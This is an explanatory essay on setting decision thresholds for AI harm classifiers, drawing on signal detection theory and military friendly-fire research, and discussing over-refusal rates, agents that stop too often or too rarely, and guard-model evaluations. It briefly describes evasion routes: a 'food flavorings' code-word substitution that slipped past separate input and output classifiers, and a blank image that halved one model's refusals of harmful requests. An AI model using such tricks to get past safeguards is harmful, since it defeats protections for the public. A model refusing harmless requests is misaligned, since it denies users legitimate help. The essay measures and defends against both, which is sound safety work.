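# Setting Decision Thresholds for Harm Classifiers: Lessons from Combat Identification

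## Two errors, one threshold: the classifier's decision and the soldier's

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a request to an AI system, or the system's answer or action, is to be harmful. The company that runs the system sets a threshold on that score, and the system refuses, blocks or flags whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful uses but also turns away more people with harmless requests. Armed forces have faced a decision of the same form for much longer in combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral before firing on it. Since the Gulf War of 1991, military researchers have studied how people make that decision and what pushes them towards one error or the other. Some of their findings may help people set thresholds for AI systems, depending on how similar the two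 decisions are.

### A request and a car

A user who asks an AI model how to isolate the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash might be a poisoner or a pharmacologist. Scientists took that step while developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The AI company Anthropic uses captopril in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) to explain why good and bad uses of biology are hard to tell apart. Live vaccines raise the same difficulty, because their makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The wording of a request rarely shows which use the person intends, and capable people with bad intentions know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

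Suppose a car keeps rolling towards a military checkpoint after the soldiers have signalled it to stop. The driver may have a bomb, or may simply not have seen the signal. The soldiers have a few seconds to decide whether to fire. In March 2010 the journalist Richard Oppel reported that American and NATO troops in Afghanistan, firing from checkpoints and passing convoys, had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer. None of the victims had proved to be a danger to the troops. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the force, said that many of the vehicles had families in them (Talking Points Memo, *Candor*). He added that he was not criticising the soldiers, who had to decide very fast in unclear situations.

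In both cases the decider must choose between acting and holding back without being able to see a key fact, so there are four possible outcomes. In signal detection theory, the standard theory of such decisions, each outcome has a name. If the car carries a bomb, firing is a hit and holding fire is a miss. If the car is harmless, firing is a false alarm and letting it pass is a correct rejection. Similarly, refusing the poisoner is a hit and answering him is a miss, while refusing the pharmacologist is a false alarm and answering her is a correct rejection.

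Two rates summarise a decider's record. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases on which the decider acts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which the decider acts. The Afghan figures give neither. They count 110 people killed or wounded in false alarms, but nobody counted the harmless cars that soldiers let through, so the false-alarm rate cannot be calculated. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful or hostile, and it does not depend on the decider's skill.

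### Scores and thresholds

Signal detection theory models a decider as reducing the evidence to a single quantity and acting whenever that quantity passes a threshold, according to the summary in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act. The quantity is the soldier's confidence that a contact is hostile, or the classifier's score. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms, and raising it produces fewer of both. Reducing misses and false alarms at the same time requires better evidence or a better way of reading it. The theory measures the ability to tell cases apart (d′) separately from the willingness to act (c).

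*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a filter named Jev scored each prompt before it reached a language model. Jev blocked prompts that scored above an upper threshold. It let prompts in a middle range through, but checked the model's answer before the user could see it. One of the test sets was XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that merely sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates the second kind with a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. At the input, Jev blocked 181 of the unsafe prompts and 24 of the safe ones, a hit rate of about 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent. Across all 720 harmful prompts in the experiment, most of them from a second benchmark, Jev reduced the share that received an answer from 73.2 to 2.4 percent.

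The base rate in that experiment was deliberately set very high, with 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, so about three in four were harmful. The base rate in ordinary traffic is lower. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, even though it had tuned them conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests.

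### Where classifiers sit

Jev read prompts and, for doubtful ones, answers too. Reading the two separately can let attacks through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who told a model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of certain chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half but took 50 percent more computing power. A later version that needed less computing power refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of real traffic.

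That rate is nearly two hundred times lower than Jev's on XSTest, but the difference is weak evidence of which classifier is better. Anthropic's screened mainly for requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, and most of the harmless queries it screened were far from the line between harmless and harmful, while the safe prompts in XSTest are all close to it. A false-alarm rate always depends on which harmless cases the classifier or soldier encounters. A crew that sees friendly tanks only in its own assembly area will hardly ever fire on one.

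Classifiers can also check the actions of an AI agent, which carries out a task by issuing commands, for example to delete files or send data to another machine. The classifier can score each command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares such a classifier with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Both figures are hit rates. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates from the experiment, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to block.

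### From a blob to a target

On the military side, Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, divide the decision into four stages, following earlier British work:

- Detection: is there anything there that might be a target?
- Classification: what kind of thing is it?
- Identification: whose side is it on?
- Action: what should be done about it under the rules in force?

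A tank gunner looking through a thermal sight may first see a small blob that could be a vehicle or a large warm rock. A vehicle may have wheels or tracks, and a tracked vehicle may be a tank or a troop carrier. Even the exact model of a tank may not show whether it is friendly or hostile. In 1991, Syria fought on the American side with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq. These stages of identification also do not always come in order, since a radio emission can reveal that an enemy is present before anyone knows what he is driving or where he is (Dean and Handley, 2006, *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification*).

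The division is also useful for classifiers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In military terms, the system detected a request and classified it as biology, but mostly skipped identification, like a gunner who fires at every tank. The company later retrained the classifier to recognise harmless biology in more detail. In its tests, the system diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

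### The Gulf War and the count of friendly fire

The Gulf War made friendly fire, meaning mistaken fire on one's own or allied forces, a sizeable research field. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle in that war, or 24 percent, while military writers had long used a figure of about 2 percent. The House Armed Services Committee asked for a study, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical questions, produced *Who Goes There* (1993). By then the Defense Department had started several new programmes against friendly fire and sped up others, and the Army had begun to put stray friendly vehicles into its exercises so that soldiers could practise not shooting.

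The kind of mistake mattered as well as the number. In the Second World War, the worst friendly-fire incidents came from bombers and artillery, whose crews often could not see whom they were hitting. In the Gulf War, an unusually large share of incidents came from gunners who could see the target but misidentified it. Researchers can study this kind of error in a laboratory.

Was 24 percent really exceptional? The Office of Technology Assessment thought that earlier rates had been much higher than anyone admitted, and that 15 to 20 percent "may be the norm." Its evidence came from a handful of medical surveys:

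| Survey | Share due to friendly fire |
|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44, one battalion | 13% of deaths, 14% of wounded |
| Bougainville, 1944, all recorded deaths | 15% of deaths |
| Bougainville, 1944, autopsies only | 24% of deaths |
| Vietnam, 1967–69, four types of weapon only | 11% of all casualties |
| Gulf War, 1991, all US forces | 24% of deaths, 15% of wounded |

These figures are uncertain. The two Bougainville figures come from the same campaign but differ by nine points. The Vietnam figure is a minimum, since it covers only wounds from weapons that almost certainly belonged to the American side. The results also depend on how friendly fire is defined. The battalion doctor who made the first survey included weapons accidents and arrived at 16 and 19 percent. For most of the century, casualty forms had no entry for friendly fire, and an officer's report of it could end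 a career. Part of the increase in 1991 reflects better detection. American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a trace on whatever they hit, so investigators could prove mistakes that would have been recorded as enemy fire in earlier wars.

The choice of denominator affects the rate at least as much. According to Dean and Handley, friendly fire caused nearly 80 percent of British combat losses in 1991, largely because the Iraqis inflicted so few. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the American study, mentions comparing the 35 American friendly-fire deaths with 20,000 or more enemy deaths instead, which gives a rate far below 1 percent. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, which would require a count of the friendly contacts that crews saw and did not fire on.

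The casualty figures are also limited as evidence about thresholds because many incidents had other causes. In an Army review of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, misidentification was the main cause in 26 percent, and poor coordination between units in 45 percent. In the coordination failures, a gunner with a perfect threshold would still have been in the wrong place or unaware that friendly troops were ahead of him.

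### The mapping and its weak points

The correspondence between the two decisions looks like this:

| Signal detection | Combat identification | Harm classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The contact is hostile | The request, answer or action is harmful |
| Acting | Firing | Refusing, blocking or flagging |
| Hit | Firing on an enemy | Stopping something harmful |
| False alarm | Friendly fire, or firing on a civilian | False refusal |
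| Miss | Failure to fire on an enemy | Missed harm |
| Correct rejection | Holding fire on a friend or civilian | Letting something harmless through |
| Threshold | How sure one must be before firing | Score above which the system acts |
| Base rate | Share of contacts that are hostile | Share of cases that are harmful |

Researchers in both fields already score decisions the same way. Bryant and Smith had people play an infantry soldier in a simulated landscape, told them to shoot only enemies, and scored the shots as hits and false alarms. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, scored 13 language models similarly, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. No published study seems to apply the combat findings to harm classifiers. Applying them relies on an analogy,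 and each concept needs its own test, because people and classifiers could be scored the same way and still respond quite differently to the consequences of errors, expectations or aids.

One difficulty is that "harmful" is harder to define than "enemy." Whether an answer about snake venom is harmful depends partly on who reads it and partly on how a company defines harm, while a tank either belongs to the enemy or doesn't, and someone can usually check after the battle. Anthropic trains its biology classifier on written rules about what to block, and when it rewrote those rules in 2026, some requests that had counted as correct blocks became false refusals.

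The larger difficulty is that the errors have such different consequences. With modern weapons the first shot is often fatal, so a soldier's false alarm usually cannot be undone. A false refusal rarely kills anyone. When the biology classifier fires, Fable 5 passes the request to a less capable model, and the user gets a poorer answer. When the classifier for agents blocks a command, the agent usually finds another route or asks. The harm can add up, especially for researchers whose whole field triggers the classifier, but it is far less serious than a mistaken shooting. Misses, however, are often worse for the classifier. A tank crew that fails to fire on an enemy mainly puts itself at risk, whereas a classifier that misses a request for help with a biological weapon endangers a great many uninvolved people. Anthropic gave the possibility of catastrophe as its reason for accepting so many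 false refusals at launch, while in Afghanistan McChrystal issued rules to make his soldiers slower to shoot. Both may have been right. A threshold that suits a checkpoint is therefore no guide to where a classifier's should be, though knowledge of how and why thresholds move could carry over.

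## Ability and willingness: sensitivity and criterion

When a classifier begins to stop more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything. We can tell which by using the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to calculate sensitivity (d′), which measures ability, and the criterion (c), which measures willingness to act.

### Two overlapping curves

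Suppose a company runs thousands of harmless requests through its classifier and plots the scores. In the simplest model, the scores form a bell curve. The scores of harmful requests form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmless requests look alarming and some harmful ones look ordinary. The threshold is a vertical line through both curves. The hit rate (H) is the share of the harmful curve to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of the harmless curve to the right of it.

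Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is the distance from the point halfway between the centres to the threshold. Anyone who knows H and F can calculate both without seeing the curves, using a function, z, that converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.9) is 1.28, while z(0.2) is −0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The formulas are:

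d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the decider demands more evidence before refusing or firing, and a negative c means less. Here are two classifiers tested on the same requests:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Classifier B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | +0.22 |

A and B are equally good at telling the two kinds of request apart. They differ only in that A refuses more readily, so someone who looked only at hit rates would prefer A. If the operator raised A's threshold by 0.44 standard deviations, A would produce the same results as B.

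Every threshold gives one pair of rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for all possible thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A and B are two points on the same curve. A more sensitive classifier has a higher curve, and the difference matters most when the operator can tolerate few false alarms:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if d′ = 2.12 | Hit rate if d′ = 3 |
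|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 10% | 80% | 96% |
| 5% | 68% | 91% |
| 1% | 42% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 46% |

The area under the ROC curve, another measure of ability, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a d′ of 2.12 gives 0.93.

Jev's two rates on XSTest, about 90 and 10 percent, give a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of almost exactly zero.

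### When the curves differ in width

The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves are equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes with the threshold even though the classifier stays the same. Suppose the centres are two of the harmless curve's standard deviations apart, and the harmful curve is one and a half times as wide. A threshold with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent then has a hit rate of 78 percent, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.6. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 1 percent lowers the hit rate to 41 percent but raises the calculated d′ to 2.1, as if the classifier had improved.

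Researchers can check whether the two curves are equally wide by measuring the hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds and plotting z(H) against z(F). Curves of equal width give a straight line with a slope of 1, and a wider harmful curve gives a lower slope. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, did this for three small language models answering factual questions, to measure how well the probability a model gave its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and setting, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.65 in the models trained to follow instructions. Human recognition memory gives about 0.8. The study didn't test refusals, but its results are a reason to distrust the assumption of equal widths. Most of the studies below rely on that assumption, so a small change in d′ that accompanies a large change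 in c may be an artefact of it.

Cacioli also found that a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, does not work like a threshold. Raising the temperature moved the criterion, but it also increased the area under the ROC curve, while the share of correct answers fell. A higher temperature changes the model's answers, and so changes the cases it is judging.

### A shooting game in Toronto

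Bryant and Smith wanted to know how a soldier's decisions change when the signs of friend and enemy become less reliable. In each of ten blocks, their players watched from a fixed position as 10 friends and 10 enemies walked one at a time through a simulated town. The sides differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused on the way. In the first and last blocks, these features were completely reliable. In each of the other eight, two figures on one side had one feature of the other side. For example, two enemies might wear the green Canadian uniform, or two friends might carry AK-47s.

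Players hit more than 80 percent of the enemies in every block and shot 15 to 25 percent of the friends. Sensitivity did not change reliably from block to block. The changes emphasized in the abstract were in the criterion, with players slightly more willing to shoot when enemies had misleading features and much less willing when friends did.

The data hardly support this account, which appears to have the direction reversed. The report gives the same formula for c as the one above, so a positive value means reluctance to shoot, but its text describes a positive value as readiness. The results fit the formula. Only the block in which two friends walked towards the player had significantly more hits than the opening block, and its c was negative. With the sign corrected, players were a little readier to shoot when some friends looked like enemies and a little more reluctant when some enemies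 looked like friends. This holds in six of the eight blocks, all but the two that varied the pause.

Even these shifts do not necessarily mean that anyone became more or less willing to shoot. A player who always holds fire on green uniforms will not shoot the two enemies who wear them, so the hit rate falls and c rises even though the player's rule has not changed. A change in c is evidence of changed willingness only if the cases have stayed the same.

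The shifts were also small. No block's criterion differed significantly from the opening block's, and only two differed from the closing block's. Some blocks differed from one another, but ten blocks make 45 pairs, and the test did not correct for multiple comparisons. The finding that sensitivity stayed the same is not secure either. Each block had only 10 friends, so one mistaken shot changes a player's false-alarm rate by ten percentage points. The test result printed for d′ is also identical to the one for false alarms, which looks like a copying error. The experiment shows well how to score combat identification, but it does not establish how misleading features affect the threshold.

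### System prompts and blank images

Experiments with language models avoid part of this problem, because researchers can put the same requests to the same model under different conditions. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. They wrote 72 prompts in eight families, such as "Refuse", "Answer" and "Clarify", at three levels of detail. Ten openly available models each received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

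All 13 models in the study, including three leading commercial ones, were more willing to refuse under Refuse prompts (average criterion c = 0.30) than under Answer prompts (0.55). For a model with the average sensitivity, a d′ of about 2.4, that difference would raise refusals from about 74 to 81 percent for unsafe requests and from 4 to 7 percent for safe ones. More detailed prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed almost the same, at 2.36 and 2.41. Sensitivity depended far more on the choice of model, with d′ ranging from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten open models.

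Because of cost, the commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests, so their individual scores mean little. The method also counts every response other than a refusal as compliance, so answering an unsafe request with a safe alternative or a clarifying question counts as a miss. A small language model sorted the responses, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105. The effect on willingness is still fairly secure, since it appeared in every model and again when all of them answered the same 28 requests.

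Unlike a system prompt, a blank image should have no influence on refusals. To test whether it does, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, none of which mentioned an image. They tested 17 models that accept both pictures and text, some with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The image clearly moved the criterion in 17 of the 22 settings, with the model refusing more in 10 and less in 7.

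| Setting | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | −0.34 | −0.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | +0.01 | +0.85 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | −0.75 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 40.9% → 45.3% | 92.7% → 91.6% | −0.19 | −0.03 |

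With the blank image, the LLaVA model refused fewer harmful and harmless requests and its d′ did not change, which is close to a pure shift in criterion. Pixtral refused half as many harmful requests but no fewer harmless ones, so the image made it worse at telling them apart. Across all 22 settings, d′ fell in 8, rose in 3 and showed no clear change in 11. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image. Neutral text of the same length had no such effect in most of the models that the image affected.

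### Agents that should stop

An AI agent can do harm even when the user means none, for instance by cancelling a flight before checking that the replacement exists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in *AGENTABSTAIN* to test whether agents notice such problems. One task in each pair is sound. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, that should make the agent stop or ask. Stopping on the changed task is a hit, and stopping on the sound task is a false alarm.

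The 17 models differed in both ability and willingness. Sensitivity ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same sensitivity, 1.78 and 1.73, but their criteria were 0.47 and 0.01. These values imply that GPT-5.5 stopped on about 66 percent of the tasks where it should have and 9 percent of the sound ones, while Opus stopped on about 80 percent and 19 percent, respectively. The newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was more reluctant to stop than V3.2, with a criterion of 0.76 compared with 0.49, but its sensitivity was similar, at 1.32 compared with 1.27.

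Liu and colleagues then added a strict instruction to three models' prompts, telling them to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to stop if it was not. Gemini 3 Flash became much readier to stop, with c falling from 0.85 to 0.24, but its d′ also rose, from 1.49 to 1.90. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed in a similar way. Gupta and Tanwisuth had found no such gain from more detailed prompts. The results probably differ because the strict instruction told the agents what to look for. Liu and colleagues also knew which problems the test contained when they wrote it, so the gain may be smaller when the problems are unfamiliar. Opus 4.7 was already close to neutral, and the instruction made it too ready to stop.

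Unlike these studies, which all measure willingness to refuse or stop, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* measures willingness to go ahead, so a positive criterion means that a model does too little. The researchers asked 44 open models whether a tool would help in a simple physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored how much each tool would help or harm. Among the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well, 18 said yes less often than the rule warranted. Size did not explain the differences. Two releases of the same Mistral model, both with 24 billion parameters, fell on opposite sides of the neutral point.

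### "It refuses more, so it is safer"

People often treat a rise in refusals as a rise in safety. That conclusion needs several premises, and any of them can fail.

It assumes that some of the extra refusals are of harmful requests. With the blank image, Qwen3.8-27B refused about 50 more requests in total, but slightly fewer of the harmful ones. That drop could be chance, but there is no sign of added protection. The assumption is safe when the only change is a lower threshold, because a lower threshold cannot let more harm through. In the 14 settings where the image clearly changed refusals of both harmless and harmful requests, both rose or both fell. But the total number of refusals does not show whether only the threshold has changed.

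The conclusion also assumes that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. A company that tested the LLaVA model with text alone would have found that it refused 62 percent of harmful requests, but any user could have cut that rate to 29 percent by attaching a white rectangle.

A model that refuses more harmful requests is not necessarily better at recognising harm. Without an image, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off refused 99.2 percent of the harmful requests and 87.4 percent of the harmless ones. Gemma-3-12B refused 76.9 percent of the harmful requests and 4.5 percent of the harmless ones. Gemma was much better at recognising harm, with a d′ of 2.42 against Qwen's 1.25. If its curves were equally wide and its threshold adjustable, Gemma could match Qwen's hit rate while refusing about half of the harmless requests.

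Finally, "safer" has to mean that the harm prevented outweighs the harm done by the additional false refusals. That depends on how serious each type of error is and how common harmful requests are, which also determine the best threshold.

### What a new threshold can repair

Moving the threshold can fix a classifier only if the desired pair of rates is on its ROC curve. A company that wants to stop 90 percent of harmful requests and refuse no more than 1 percent of harmless ones needs a classifier with a d′ of at least 3.6. If its classifier has a d′ of 2.12, the company can meet either target by moving the threshold but not both, so it has to improve the classifier or accept a worse result.

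A single accuracy figure hides this difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives the example of two models that had to decide when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over the cases that needed a call and those that did not. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, so it needs a lower threshold, while Phi called it most of the time and needs a higher one.

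The same study compared the two kinds of repair. The researchers pushed the internal activity of four models toward saying yes, then trained each original model to imitate its altered version. This made the models more willing to say yes and raised accuracy on new questions by one to five points, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points. However, the improvement in sensitivity did not carry over to other tests, while the change in willingness did. A company that wants a better harm classifier should therefore train it on cases like those it will classify.

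A change of threshold needs testing on such cases too. When researchers pushed five models towards action on five tests, the average of each model's two accuracies fell in 12 of the 25 combinations. When they used fifty labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and size of the push, it fell in only one. Fifty examples are enough to show that a model is far too cautious or far too bold, but too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, because most samples of that size would contain no false alarms.

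Some failures call for more information. If the pharmacologist and the poisoner send the same question about snake venom, both get the same score, and no threshold can separate them. The classifier would need other evidence, such as who is asking or what they asked before. The same is true of agents that never discover the problem. Liu and colleagues studied tasks in which the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had begun work. In 23 percent of the failures, the agent never came across it, so greater caution about what it had seen would not have helped. In 74 percent, a tool's output had included the warning and the agent carried on. The researchers regard these mainly as failures to comply, which suggests that a lower threshold would help. That may be too optimistic, because a model can process a warning without recognizing it as a reason to stop, and then the fault is one of ability.

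### Is there a score at all?

A separate harm classifier decides whether to refuse by comparing a score with a threshold. The operator can try every threshold on a set of labelled cases and draw the ROC curve directly, without assuming that the scores follow bell curves. But a language model that decides for itself whether to refuse does not display a score, and some evidence suggests that it does not decide by comparing one with a threshold.

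In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, models distinguished tools that would help from tools that would harm. If they were weighing a graded score, they should also have said yes more often when a tool would help a lot than when it would help a little, but none reliably did. Four of the models seemed cautious mostly because they preferred the word "No", and their apparent caution largely disappeared when the question was reversed so that "No" meant going ahead. A model's criterion on the physical questions did not consistently predict its criterion elsewhere, and on one of the tool-calling tests the correlation was practically zero.

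If the blank image added the same amount to every request's score, the refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests would change exactly as if the threshold had moved, so the rates alone cannot show which happened. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked inside some of the models. When the image comes after the request, it cannot affect how the model has processed the request's words, yet refusals still changed. In one model, they measured the average change that the image made to the internal state just before the answer, then added that change to the internal state for requests without an image. Refusals of 100 harmless requests rose from 44 to 65, compared with 39 after a random change of the same size. So the image seems to act late, close to the decision, though the experiment does not show whether the model's assessment of harm also changes.

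The objection is right about the mechanism, but the measures are still useful. The measures d′ and c summarise hit and false-alarm rates, which are facts about behaviour. Whatever happened inside the model, the measures show whether a change in its behaviour reduced errors overall or exchanged one kind for another. The objection does rule out treating c as a fixed trait that a company can measure once and rely on everywhere.

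Researchers can't observe a soldier's score directly, so they infer his threshold from what he does. In this respect, his decisions are more like a language model's own refusals than like the output of a separate classifier, whose threshold stays fixed unless the operator changes it. Combat findings about drifting thresholds are therefore most relevant to models that make their own refusal decisions, and to the people who set a classifier's threshold or review its flags.

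## Deriving a threshold from costs and base rate

An operator who knows how bad each kind of error is, and how common harmful requests are, can calculate the best threshold in a few lines, but finding those numbers is much harder. Many developers of guard models, the classifiers that screen a language model's traffic, choose a threshold without these numbers, even though any threshold implicitly weights one kind of error against the other.

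### The rule

Let C_F be the cost of refusing a harmless request and C_M the cost of letting a harmful one through. Suppose that, given everything the classifier can see, a request has a probability q of being harmful. Refusing it is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_F. Answering it is a mistake with probability q, so answering has an expected cost of q × C_M. Refusing is cheaper when

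q > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If one missed harm is as bad as 1,000 false refusals, the operator should refuse any request with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful. This threshold would still let most requests through, because an ordinary request is far less likely to be harmful.

The probability q depends on the base rate, p, and on the evidence in the request. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable it is if the request is harmful than if it is harmless. Bayes' rule combines the two:

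q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

The condition on q above is the same as requiring q / (1 − q) to be greater than C_F / C_M. So the operator should refuse when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_F / C_M]

The rarer harm is, the higher β should be, and the costlier a miss is, the lower it should be. To turn β into a position on the classifier's scale, we need the shape of the two score curves. If they are bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance c from the midpoint is e to the power of d′ × c, which gives

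c = ln β / d′

If the widths differ, the rule about the likelihood ratio still holds but this last formula does not.

*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a drug study in monkeys, uses a slightly fuller form of the same formulas. They follow from an equation in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) that gives the expected value of any threshold, using a separate value for each of the four outcomes. In this form, C_F is the value of a correct rejection minus the value of a false alarm, and C_M is the value of a hit minus the value of a miss. C_M is therefore the harm that a refusal prevents, which can be much less than the harm the user intends.

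### A worked example

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, that a missed harm is as bad as 1,000 false refusals, and that the classifier has a d′ of 3. Then β is 9,999 divided by 1,000, or about 10. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, and dividing it by the d′ of 3 gives a c of 0.77. At this threshold the classifier stops 77 percent of harmful requests and refuses 1.2 percent of harmless ones.

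A million requests would include 100 harmful ones. The classifier would stop 77 of them and refuse about 11,700 harmless requests. If each missed harmful request counts as 1,000 false refusals, the errors add up to the equivalent of about 35,000 false refusals, compared with 100,000 with no classifier. A threshold halfway between the curves would stop 93 of the harmful requests but refuse 67,000 harmless ones, for a total of about 73,000. A weaker classifier with a d′ of 2.12 would do almost as badly, with a total of 67,000, even at its own best threshold.

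The next table uses the same classifier and base rate and varies only the number of false refusals that would be as bad as one missed harm.

| Price of a missed harm | β | c | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.54 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.77 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | −0.77 | 99% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | −1.54 | 99.9% | 51% |

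A tenfold change in either the ratio of error costs or the base rate moves the threshold by 0.77 standard deviations. It seems quite likely that an operator will be unsure of the cost ratio by a factor of 100, and such an operator cannot tell whether to refuse 1 percent of harmless requests or 23 percent. A better classifier also reduces this problem, because the shift is inversely proportional to d′.

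### Capping false refusals

Operators often work in the opposite direction, first deciding what share of harmless requests they are willing to refuse and then stopping as much harm as they can within that limit. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, gives an explicit example. The filter's developers search for the threshold with the best F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, among those with a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent. They chose this limit because operators had reported that users start to ignore or bypass the filter when the rate exceeds roughly 1 percent.

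A cap on false refusals is practical because the operator doesn't need to know the base rate or how much harm a miss does. Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so a sample of it is enough to measure false refusals. A cap also makes classifiers easy to compare. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a combined one, and in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set both systems to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The drop in successful attacks after the change therefore probably came from better detection, not from a greater tendency to refuse.

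A low cap on false refusals can let a lot of harm through. If the classifier in the worked example may refuse only 0.05 percent of harmless requests, it stops 39 percent of harmful ones. Its β is about 215, which is right only if a missed harm is as bad as 46 false refusals. If a missed harm is actually as bad as 1,000 false refusals, the errors in a million requests are as bad as about 62,000 false refusals, compared with 35,000 without the cap.

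Anthropic's latest classifier refused 0.05 percent of real queries, but the 39 percent is not an estimate of its hit rate, because that figure assumes a d′ of 3 and the classifier's d′ on weapons questions may well be far higher. With the same cap, a very good classifier would still stop most harmful requests, 76 percent at a d′ of 4 and 96 percent at a d′ of 5.

A fixed cap also doesn't adjust when the base rate changes. If attackers discovered a new technique and harmful requests became ten times as common, the best threshold in the worked example would fall from 0.77 to 0. The threshold set by the cap would stay the same, which would imply that a missed harm is as bad as about 5 false refusals, down from 46.

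### The price implied by any threshold

The formula for β also works in reverse. Anyone who knows the threshold and can estimate the base rate can calculate the price that would make that threshold optimal:

C_M / C_F = (1 − p) / (p × β)

A simpler method, which does not require bell curves, is to lower the threshold slightly and count how many more harmless requests the classifier refuses for each additional harmful one it stops. If an operator thinks that trade is only just worth making, the count is the most harmless requests they would refuse to stop one more harmful one.

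Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, are unusually open about the weights they used. They trained small classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from a Google model's internal activity, and chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5. Because these weights apply to rates, they already include the base rate, so β is 50 divided by 5, or 10, as in the worked example. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, this β implies that a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false refusals. If 1 in a million is, it implies that a missed attack is as bad as 100,000. We can't tell from the weights alone which of these the researchers had in mind.

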